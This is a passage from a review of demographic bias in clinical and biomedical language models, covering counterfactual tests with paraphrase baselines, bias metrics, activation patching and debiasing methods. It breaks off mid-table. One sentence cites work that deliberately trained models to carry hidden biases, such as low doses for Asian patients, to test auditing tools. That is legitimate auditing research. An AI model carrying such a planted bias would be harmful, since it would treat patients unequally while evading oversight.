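QA-GNN's graph did not help much. The largest change came from combining gender and sexual orientation. Describing the patient as a homosexual woman changed 23% of BioLinkBERT's answers. Names also changed 6.0% to 8.5% of BioLinkBERT's answers and 10.5% to 12.6% of QA-GNN's.

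The last row is a control, which few studies of this kind include. Swapping "patient" for "person" in the opening sentence adds no information about the patient, yet it changed two answers in 100. The seven changes for "Black" could therefore be chance, but the 14 or 15 for "homosexual" are much harder to explain that way. However, the control replaces only one word, while making a patient female replaces "patient" and every "they" in the question, which would probably change more answers whatever the words meant.

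Neither system did well on the exam. BioLinkBERT answered 40% of the neutral questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25%. When a model rates several answers almost equally, a small change in the question can switch its choice. BioLinkBERT changed 14 answers when the patient was described as "homosexual": five from right to wrong, three from wrong to right and six from one wrong answer to another. Its accuracy therefore fell by only two points. Shaier and colleagues also tested a version built on a language model trained on general English. Up to 17% of its answers changed with the patient's stated gender, but its accuracy on the neutral questions was exactly 25%, so this result shows little except that guesses are unstable.

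### Any edit can move a model

Researchers who run counterfactual tests usually assume that the patient's stated identity caused any change in the model's output. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* states that if two versions of a case get different diagnoses, "the demographic change caused the difference".

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that this does not follow, because changing a patient's gender in a text also changes its wording, and language models react to changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion weights changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the swap, and to 14.1% when they instead reworded part of each question without changing the gender. The difference was not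 significant (p = 0.272).

The result was different for a model with 70 billion weights. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of its answers (68 of 919) and rewording changed 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). So the larger model did respond to gender itself, but gender swaps changed only about 13 more answers than rewording did, and counting all 68 would overstate the effect.

The rewording has to be about as extensive as the edit it is compared with. In a separate test on medical triage, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could look after themselves at home. The model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. For each edited text, they therefore measured the share of tokens that had changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed about the same share. In one message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single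 token, so the matching paraphrase also changed just one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

### Measuring the excess

Yang and colleagues used several measures of change. The simplest is the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change. It ignores any shift that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does register such shifts. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

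JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02.

For each text, they then calculated

excess = JSD(original, identity changed) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

and used a paired t-test to check whether the average excess was above zero. A flip rate gives one figure for the whole dataset, so for that they redrew the set of texts 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and counted how often the identity edit still changed more answers than the paraphrase.

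The researchers also checked that the method can detect a large effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller of two Llama models changed 87% of its answers and the larger one changed 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answers to the same question.

### MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues used the method to re-examine *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models and people make triage decisions. Gourabathina and colleagues took 100 descriptions of patients, half written by GPT-4 and half posted on Reddit by people asking for medical advice. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure or made the language more colourful. Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at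 home, should see a doctor or needed tests or other resources. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to gender and style.

The paraphrase baseline removed almost all of this effect. Of 120 tests on two Llama models, only five remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All five were tests of colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

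The figure of five in 120 is weaker evidence against an effect than it appears. The tests covered four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, and some of the measures could not have shown an effect. The smaller model recommended tests or other resources for 99 of the 100 original patients, so its answers had little room to change. JSD does not have this weakness, and it also showed no significant effect of gender, but with only 100 patients, the study could have missed a small one.

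The original comparison between models and people has a related problem. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here a is the answer to the original text and b is the answer to the edited one. High mutual information means that the first answer predicts the second well, but the value cannot be high if nearly all patients get the same answer. Suppose a model says "yes" to the same 99 patients out of 100 both times. Its mutual information is only 0.06, even though none of its answers changed. A person who says "yes" to half the patients and changes ten answers, five in each direction, scores 0.37 and so looks much more stable.

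The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended more resources, so at least part of their apparent instability could come from how it was measured. Yang and colleagues found that the Llama models did not respond to gender more than to other edits, but they did not repeat the human half of the experiment, so it remains unclear whether models or people are more easily swayed.

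### Pain treatment

The other medical study they re-examined, *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021), used 50 cases in which a patient should get pain relief and varied the patient's name, race and gender. GPT-3's average probability of refusing pain relief was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men. Four races and two genders gave 28 pairs of groups to compare, and 13 of the differences were significant after correction. None would have changed a decision, because the probability of refusal never reached 50%. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

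Yang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, which is somewhat relevant here because BioGPT uses GPT-2's design. They found five significant differences, three of which went against Asian men. For four of the five, paraphrasing the case also had a significant effect.

That casts doubt on the original finding without refuting it, because two effects can both be significant and still differ greatly in size. Paraphrasing also shifted the average probability of refusal in all 28 comparisons at p < 0.05, so GPT-5.2's rewording apparently had a systematic effect of its own. The largest demographic difference, GPT-2 being 2.9 percentage points more likely to refuse Asian men than Hispanic men, was the only one without a matching paraphrase effect after correction.

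A direct comparison of the two effects is more convincing. When Yang and colleagues compared Asian men with white men, using the paraphrase as the baseline, the effect of race on GPT-2 was close to zero (p = 0.427). They did not report the same test for Asian and Hispanic men.

Names could explain some of the original result. Logé and colleagues gave each patient a first name typical of the patient's group, such as Qiang or Bradley, and noticed that both models sometimes got the name wrong, mostly when it was Asian. An unfamiliar name may cause errors regardless of what it implies about race. *EQUITRIAGE* controls for this by replacing a name with another typical of the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

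### Size and direction

The same method can detect bias. Yang and colleagues applied it to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, where they expected models to associate men with the higher-status job. They asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession, then swapped the gender and asked again. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. The effect was highly significant against the paraphrase baseline.

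But few answers changed. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, because the models' confidence in the profession was usually so high that a shift of 0.5 did not change the answer. Yang and colleagues found the bias most clearly with a regression, which estimates the direction of an effect as well as its size.

Flip rates and JSD measure how much a model's output changes, but not in which direction. Suppose a paraphrase moves a patient's predicted risk by two percentage points, up in some notes and down in others, while changing "man" to "woman" always lowers it by one point. The paraphrase has the larger effect, but only the gender change systematically disadvantages a group. Yang and colleagues did not report a test of direction for gender in the MedQA or MedPerturb data, so they could have missed a small, consistent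 bias there.

They also acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical text is certain to preserve its meaning. For example, "somewhat intense" and "fairly intense" pain may mean different things to a doctor. If a paraphrase does change the meaning, the baseline is too high and the test can miss a real effect of identity. A result that does not exceed the baseline therefore does not rule out an effect of identity.

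### Clinical BERT results without a baseline

Yang and colleagues did not test any clinical BERT model, and most of the evidence on such models comes from studies without a comparable baseline. The problem affects some of them more than others:

- Van Aken and colleagues made no neutral edits. Their averages do measure direction, and random effects of wording should largely cancel out over 9,829 notes. Systematic ones would not, and the fall in predicted mortality after any mention of ethnicity looks like one. The differences between ethnic groups are safer evidence than the differences from notes with no mention.
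- Soetan's comparison with white men controls for the effect of inserting a description, but not for the effect of the particular words.
- Kim and colleagues did not compare two descriptions of the same group. Bio_ClinicalBERT's overlap of 0.86 between women and men means little without knowing the overlap between, say, "woman" and "lady".
- Shaier and colleagues had a baseline for BioLinkBERT, but it was a single changed word.

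The recall gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured do not have this problem, because they come from real, unedited notes.

A suitable control would not be hard to add. Logé and colleagues suggested in 2021 that testers could describe the patient with an irrelevant word such as "short". *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, subtracts a model's inconsistency within one gender from its inconsistency between genders. Van Aken and colleagues had already collected the different ways in which the training notes describe each group, so they could have replaced one term for a woman with another and measured how much the predictions changed. Testers could also compare the effect of identity with the effect of something that ought to matter. *DeVisE* (2025), which tests larger medical models, changes either a demographic detail or a vital sign such as blood pressure, so a reader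 can see whether changing the patient's ethnicity affects a prediction as much as a dangerous change in blood pressure does.

Studies of newer models often leave out such controls too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports that adding race and sex changed 20.3% of answers, but it compares them only with answers to questions that had no added description. There appears to be no counterfactual test of BioGPT on patient cases. The Q-Pain cases would be a reasonable place to start, since GPT-2 can answer them in a format that should also work for BioGPT.

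## Whether larger generative medical models show the same biases

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave the Q-Pain cases to general models much larger than BioGPT and found almost no difference between groups of patients. But larger models still exaggerate the links between illness and race when asked to make up a patient. Medical training seems to make some models more sensitive to a patient's identity and others less.

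### Pain treatment, tested again

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with its step-by-step reasoning turned on, turned off or set to a particular level. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Beam, an open model with 501 billion weights released in October 2026. None was a medical model, and the commercial ones were the smaller, cheaper models in their families.

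Young and Matthews tested all the configurations on six pain cases they had written, and 17 of the configurations on the 50 Q-Pain cases as well. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stated or suggested only by a name. The model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment, and the researchers compared each answer with the one for a white man in the same case.

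None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men.

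The results for opioids are less conclusive than those for pain ratings. Across all the Q-Pain comparisons, the study could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points, although most individual estimates were more precise. The study could easily miss a gap as small as the one between Black women and white men in GPT-3's answers. The cases also left some models little room to show bias, since nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time.

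Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

One result shows why a test needs several names for each group. Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of the difference came from one of the two names used for white men. Other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

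### Models that disagree with themselves

Studies of larger models often report how many answers change when the patient's identity changes. Answers can also change because of wording, an effect that a paraphrase baseline can measure. Generative models can even answer the same question differently, because they usually pick words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a system that makes a series of clinical decisions. Pairs of runs on identical input disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

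They also showed that counting changed answers is a weak way to detect bias. For a yes-or-no decision,

expected share of changed answers = average disagreement within the two groups + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model sends a man to intensive care with probability 0.5 and an otherwise identical woman with probability 0.6 (invented figures). Two runs on the man disagree 50% of the time, and two runs on the woman disagree 48% of the time. A run on the man and a run on the woman disagree 50% of the time, only one point above the 49% average for two runs on the same patient. A ten-point bias therefore barely changes the disagreement rate. Comparing how often the model recommends intensive care for each group would reveal the bias, given enough cases, and Young and Matthews compared groups this way.

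Young and Matthews report that swapping the patient's gender in the triage test *EQUITRIAGE* changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers from five commercial models. These figures are hard to interpret because some models change at least 9.9% of their answers when a question is simply repeated, and the tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), by Omar and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of bias. As Bellibatlu and colleagues describe it, the study attached 31 social and demographic labels to 1,000 emergency cases and found systematic differences in urgency, scans and referrals for mental health care. When the researchers re-ran 100 cases five times, the overall pattern of answers did not change significantly. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, though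 changes in wording could still contribute.

The form of the question may explain part of the conflict with the pain study. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* tested ten models mainly on relative decisions rather than judgements about one patient at a time. It also changed the demographic labels in MIMIC-IV case reports and reported a "bias rate" of 90% for ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Young and Matthews also cite a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as the names did.

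### Medical models and general ones

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested several medical models alongside general ones. It varied either a demographic detail or the patient's social and living circumstances and recorded whether the model's triage decision changed. MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models.

| Model | Medical? | Decisions changed, demographic edit | Decisions changed, social edit |
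|---|---|---|---|
| MedLLaMA2 7B | yes | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | yes | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | yes | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | yes | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | 15.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | fine-tuned version | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | no | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | no | 27.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | no | 26.3% | 27.6% |

Both the most stable model and the least stable one were medical. Each model changed its decisions about as often after a social edit as after a demographic one, which suggests that much of the variation reflects a general sensitivity to edits. The most stable models may simply give nearly every patient the same urgency.

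MedGemma did much better on exam questions. In the study by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, MedGemma 27B had the lowest answer-change rate of six models, at 16.0%, and the highest accuracy, at 87.1%. OpenBioLLM 8B, another medical model, had the highest answer-change rate, at 59.3%, and the lowest accuracy, at 55.0%. Across all six models, the correlation between accuracy and answer-change rate was −0.95, so OpenBioLLM's instability may have more to do with weak medical knowledge than with prejudice.

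The exam study has other problems. The models picked their answers partly at random, and some of the added descriptions contradicted the question. One case began with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The reported rates are also inconsistent. All six models had the same number of comparisons, so their rates should average 20.3%, the overall figure, but they average 36.0%. Each model's rate matches a whole number of questions out of the 150 used, so the rates may be the share of questions on which any of the six descriptions changed the answer.

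*CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test, finds that medical models generally do worse. They had the worst scores for stereotyping and were the most likely to link medical roles or conditions with particular nationalities. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), however, reports that the effect of medical training depends on the dataset, which fits the triage results better.

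### CLIMB: the same models before and after medical training

*CLIMB* (2024) compared four medical models with versions of the general models they were built from. All of these models are now old, but the study is still useful because comparing a medical model with an unrelated general one cannot isolate the effect of medical training.

Its intrinsic test gives the model a diagnosis followed by "is related to the name:" and records the probability of each of 40 first names, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The average probability of a group's names is that group's score, s. If μ is the mean of the scores across groups, then for each diagnosis

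AssocMAD = average over groups of |s − μ| / μ

and the final figure is the average over all diagnoses. A score of 0 means that the names of every group are equally likely. If women's names had an average probability of 0.03 and men's 0.01 (invented figures), μ would be 0.02 and AssocMAD would be 0.5.

The extrinsic test used 199 real MIMIC-IV admissions of white men with neither Medicare nor Medicaid. Zhang, Hou and colleagues asked each model to list the diagnoses, then changed the patient's stated sex, ethnicity or insurance and measured how recall changed.

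| Medical model, general model | AssocMAD | Recall on original notes | Change in recall when the man becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, Mistral 7B | 0.32, 0.29 | 20.34, 23.16 | −4.30, −3.53 |
| Meditron, LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | 0.20, 0.77 | 1.38, 26.54 | +0.54, −0.36 |
| Asclepius, LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | 0.67, 0.77 | 3.35, 26.54 | −2.14, −0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM, LLaMA 3 8B | 0.55, 0.36 | 5.15, 34.25 | −4.90, −1.05 |

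On the intrinsic test, two medical models scored worse than their general counterparts and two scored better. Asclepius's advantage depends on the choice of names. With only the most common name for each group, it scored 0.97 and LLaMA 2 scored 0.76.

Unlike the log probability bias score, AssocMAD does not correct for the prior, so a model that generally favors men's names will score badly on every illness. This seems to have happened with LLaMA 2 Chat 7B, which gave men's names a higher probability for 99% of male-only diagnoses and for practically all female-only ones, which include tuberculosis of the cervix. The model's AssocMAD score of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that it links particular illnesses with particular groups.

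On the diagnosis task, Zhang, Hou and colleagues conclude that the medical models were more sensitive to the patient's identity. However, none of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four medical models could barely do the task. OpenBioLLM's recall fell by 95% when the patient was described as a woman, but it had found only 5% of the diagnoses before that change.

Its recall fell by about 5 points whether the patient was changed to a woman or to a Black, Hispanic or Asian man. Asclepius's recall fell by 2.0 to 2.1 points with the same changes. Both models' recall rose when the insurance was changed to Medicaid or Medicare. Bias against particular groups would be unlikely to produce such uniform drops, so a fault in how these models handled the edited prompts seems more likely. BioMistral is the only medical model in the table that did the task reasonably well, and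 it was only slightly more sensitive to the patient's sex than Mistral.

### What medical text adds

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues from the Abu Dhabi health company M42 took a more controlled approach. They trained nine models from scratch, one for each combination of three designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) and three text collections. One collection, HC4, consists mostly of research papers, with some clinical guidelines and medical reference pages. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, contain general text. Each model was trained on 89 billion tokens.

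These models have only 124 to 179 million weights, fewer than BioGPT, so the experiment mainly shows how training text affects small generative models. The GPT-2 model trained on HC4 is probably the model most similar to BioGPT that anyone has tested on treatment.

The researchers took exam cases about pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They measured the probability of nine opioids and ten names of other painkillers as the next words, with and without the patient's ethnicity. The score is

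net score = medicines that became significantly more likely − medicines that became significantly less likely

For opioids it can run from −9 to +9. The table shows four of the seven ethnic groups.

| Design and training text | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, HC4 | −3 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| Llama, HC4 | +9 | +4 | +7 | +3 |
| Mistral, HC4 | +6 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
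| GPT-2, FineWeb | −9 | −5 | −8 | −7 |

The training text made a large difference. The GPT-2 model trained on FineWeb gave most opioids a lower probability after a mention of any of these groups, while the one trained on HC4 usually gave them a higher one. Model design also mattered, because three models trained on the same medical text gave conflicting results for American Indian patients. Each combination of design and training text had only one model, so chance differences in training may also have contributed.

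The scores do not show that the Llama model favours opioids for minorities. It also raised the probability of opioids for white patients, so part of the effect probably comes from mentioning ethnicity at all. For American Indian patients, it also raised the probability of nine of the ten other painkiller names, which suggests that the effect applies to painkillers generally rather than opioids in particular. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a consistent rise of 1% in a drug's probability counts as much as a doubling.

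The pattern for age was more consistent. All three models trained on HC4 had opioid scores that were positive for children (+3 to +5) and negative for elderly patients (−2 to −4). Results for sex were less clear. Most models made painkillers more likely for both men and women than for a patient of unstated sex, although the GPT-2 model trained on HC4 made opioids less likely for women.

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined training text more directly. It counted how often diseases and demographic groups appeared together in The Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared those counts with models' rankings of the groups for each disease and with real US prevalence. The models' rankings were often far from real prevalence. A model trained on a lot of text about a disease may still be wrong about who gets it, because how often people write about a group does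 not show how often its members fall ill. Zhang, Hou and colleagues point out that the comparison can cover only diseases with reliable figures for each group.

### Made-up patients

Larger models show bias most clearly when they invent patients. Zack and colleagues established the test in 2024 with GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. They asked it for short descriptions of patients with a given illness and counted the patients' races and sexes. GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis cases, although women account for about 66% of real ones. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that 97% of GPT-4's patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, were Black.

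In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers generated 36,000 cases of 18 conditions and told the models that the patients were in the United States.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a racial group off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
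| Conditions with sex off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning GPT-4, so small differences between the columns mean little. But reasoning clearly did not solve the problem. In a sample of 20 reasoning records, DeepSeek-R1's justifications described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group without using any figures.

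One innocent explanation is that the models describe a typical patient instead of a random one. If two-thirds of patients with an illness are women, a model that always describes the most common patient will describe only women. This could explain much of the exaggeration by sex, but it fits the results for race less well. Black people make up about 38% of American adults with sarcoidosis, and most Americans with hypertension are white, yet the models over-represented Black patients in both. They seem to substitute the group at highest risk for the group with the most patients.

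This bias would matter if a medical school used a model to write teaching cases. It is weaker evidence of how a model would treat a real patient, whose race and sex are already known.

### Looking inside a model

Most tests of large models examine only their answers. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where a model stores a patient's gender and race. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open general model. Of the multiple sclerosis patients it generated, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients.

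Their method, activation patching, copies numbers from one run of a model into another:

1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and save its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. Ask the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. At the same layer, replace the activations for the last piece of the illness's name with the saved ones.
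4. See whether the patient becomes a man.

They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = [P("Male") after − P("Male") before] / [1 − P("Male") before]

If the patch raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.55 (invented figures), the score would be 0.5, because 0.45 is half of the largest possible increase, 0.90.

Information about gender was concentrated in the middle of the network, around layer 18. Copying the activations there had little effect at their original strength, but doubling them made the model describe every patient as a man and left the rest of the description much the same. Activations from "prostate cancer" also worked. They even changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model's representation of the disease includes general information about maleness.

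The model's representation of race was more spread out than its representation of gender. Changing one layer had a limited effect. Changing 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better than changing one, but was less reliable than the patch for gender.

Ahsan and colleagues then used the patches to test clinical judgements. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, removed words that revealed the patient's gender, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model's answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch than with the male one, and 8.25 points more often with the Black patch than with the white one. The racial difference varied a lot between versions of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the gender difference may partly reflect real diagnosis rates.

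The patches also moved the correct diagnosis in a ranked list by 0.24 places for gender and 0.08 for race. Both shifts were significant, but each came from 500 repetitions of a single case, so they may not hold for other patients.

These results show that how a model represents a patient's gender can affect its medical answers even when the text does not mention gender. They come from one general-purpose model, and a medical model might store the same information differently. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) later trained models to have biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, to see whether auditing tools could find them. Their work does not measure how common such biases are.

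### How much weight the reviews can bear

Of the 24 studies in the 2025 review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 22 (91.7%) found some bias. This share of published studies may overstate how common bias is among the models themselves, because researchers who find no difference may never write it up, and journals may be less keen to publish it if they do.

The count is also easy to inflate, because a study that finds one biased result among many counts the same as one that finds bias throughout. Q-Pain, for example, had 28 pairs of groups. Without a correction for multiple testing, 28 independent tests of a fair model would have a 76% chance of producing at least one significant result. Many of the reviewed studies also tested models that hardly anyone still uses.

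Some studies report no effect. Young and Matthews cite an earlier one, by a different Young and colleagues, that tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases from MIMIC-IV. Race and sex made no difference to the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Young and Matthews also describe an emergency triage study in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. Tests limited to race and sex would have missed those effects.

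## Attempts to remove the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce bias by changing how a model trains, editing its data, altering its embeddings or correcting its outputs. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that attempted this for clinical AI of any kind. About 66% changed the training, 36% changed the data and 12% corrected the outputs, and some papers did more than one. Only a few experiments cover clinical BERT variants or BioGPT. Some aim to hide the patient's group from the model, and others aim to improve its accuracy for groups on which it performs poorly.

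### Training against an adversary

Zhang and colleagues tried to build a version of their clinical BERT whose embeddings would not reveal a patient's gender. They added a second network, called an adversary, to the model's pretraining. Each training step works like this:

1. BERT turns a passage from a note into an embedding.
2. The adversary guesses the patient's gender from the embedding, and training adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its guesses.
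3. Training adjusts BERT's weights to make those guesses worse, while BERT also continues its usual pretraining.

BERT's own penalty is therefore

penalty = usual pretraining penalty − λ × adversary's penalty

where λ sets how much hiding gender matters. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated their 57 prediction tasks. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9. The number with a significant gap stayed at 25 for the share of patients flagged and at 20 for specificity. They consider this improvement too small for use in a hospital. Even the fall from 13 to 9 could be due to chance, because they compared only one model of each kind and a gap that shrinks slightly can stop being significant.

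Results for other groups were no better. Hiding insurance instead of gender reduced the number of significant recall gaps for Medicaid patients from 20 to 16, but the number that disadvantaged them stayed at 16.

The method did not hide gender very well either. A new classifier trained on the finished embeddings could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too weak. It was far smaller than BERT, so BERT could produce embeddings that defeated it but still contained gender information that another classifier could use. Training an adversary of BERT's size would be impractical. The design may also have been mismatched, because the adversary appears to have received only the embedding from BERT's last layer, while the classifiers for the 57 tasks used the last four layers.

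Adversarial training can also give very different results from one run to the next. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, which did not use text models, therefore trained its models from 100 random starting points and kept the model with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. The best of 100 runs will look good partly by luck, so it needs checking on new patients.

### What would happen if it worked

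If an adversary had removed all gender information from the embeddings, a classifier that used only those embeddings would flag the same share of men and women for every illness, because its inputs would not differ between the two groups on average.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group, which goes wrong when an illness really is more common in one of them. In Zhang and colleagues' records, 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women had heart disease codes, so a classifier that flagged 32% of each could find at most 84% of the men with codes. It would also have to flag at least six in every hundred women without a code to reach 32%. Some of those women might have heart disease that their doctors had missed, but equalizing the rates would not help the model identify them.

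Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adversarial training during fine-tuning could aim for other kinds of fairness. The true diagnoses are available at that stage, so the adversary could predict gender among ill patients only, which would push the model towards equal recall.

### Deleting gendered words

Another way to hide gender is to delete the words that reveal it. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, ranked the words in MIMIC-III notes by how common they were, once for women's notes and once for men's. Leaving out a constant, each word's score was

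score = | 1 / (rank in women's notes)^(1/3) − 1 / (rank in men's notes)^(1/3) |^(3/4)

A word that ranked 10th in women's notes and 1,000th in men's would score 0.47. One that ranked 10,000th and 1,000,000th would score 0.08, so the method targets common words first. Minot and colleagues deleted words from the highest score downwards until they had removed a chosen share of the total score, and removing the first 10% meant deleting 268 words.

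After the 10% cut, the Matthews correlation coefficient of a clinical BERT fine-tuned to predict the patient's gender fell from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing.

A simpler experiment suggests that longer training might recover some of what the 268-word cut seemed to hide. On a separate set of about 1,300 documents, Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked, obviously gendered words. After one pass through the training data, BERT scored −0.06, compared with 0.94 on the full text. After ten passes, it scored 0.88 because it had learned to use other clues.

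Diagnosis accuracy mostly held up. For six of the ten most common diagnoses, it did not drop noticeably until the cuts reached about 80% of the total score. The exception was urinary tract infection, which the model could no longer predict at all after heavy cutting. It was the only one of the ten diagnoses with more female than male patients, and sex is a real risk factor for it. But the model scored only 0.23 on it before any cuts, so its accuracy could not have fallen far.

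Some of the deleted words carry medical information. "Flomax" (a drug for prostate problems) and "hypothyroidism" had the 11th and 12th strongest links to gender in the notes, so even the lightest cut would remove them.

### Projection and newer trials

Iterative null-space projection alters the embeddings instead of the text. A simple classifier learns to separate, for example, male-associated words from female-associated ones. Its weights, w, define a direction, and the method removes the part of each embedding x that lies along it:

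new embedding = x − [(x · w) / (w · w)] w

If embeddings had only two numbers and a classifier predicted gender from only the first, (0.8, 0.3) would become (0, 0.3). A new classifier is then trained to predict gender from what is left, and the process repeats. Removing the first number also removes anything else it represented, such as the difference between prostate and ovarian cancer.

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, tested projection on a very small BERT they had trained on clinical trial abstracts. They ran 35 rounds, using the disease and drug names that the model associated most strongly with men or women. A classifier's accuracy at telling the male-associated names from the female-associated ones fell from 93% to 37%.

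The altered embeddings were worse at clinical predictions than they had been before the projection. For length of hospital stay, they did worse than a BERT with no medical training. For unplanned readmission to intensive care, they still did better than the non-medical BERT. The model's small size may explain some of this damage. Its embeddings had only 128 dimensions, and 35 rounds remove up to 35 directions, more than a quarter of the total. The same number of rounds would remove less than 5% of Bio_ClinicalBERT's 768, so the harm there could be smaller.

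Agmon and colleagues prefer their own method, TeDi-BERT, which keeps gender in the embeddings. It also uses an adversary, but one that guesses whether an abstract dates from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. Trials have included more women over time. Making the older abstracts' embeddings resemble the newer ones should therefore pull the model towards findings that apply better to women. BERT could defeat the adversary by giving every abstract the same embedding, so the penalty includes a term that keeps it close to an ordinary model trained on the same abstracts:

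penalty = 0.4 × blank-filling penalty − 0.3 × adversary's penalty + 0.3 × distance from the ordinary model

The table compares the two models on MIMIC-III patients.

| Task | Patients | Ordinary medical BERT | TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, AUC (higher is better) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
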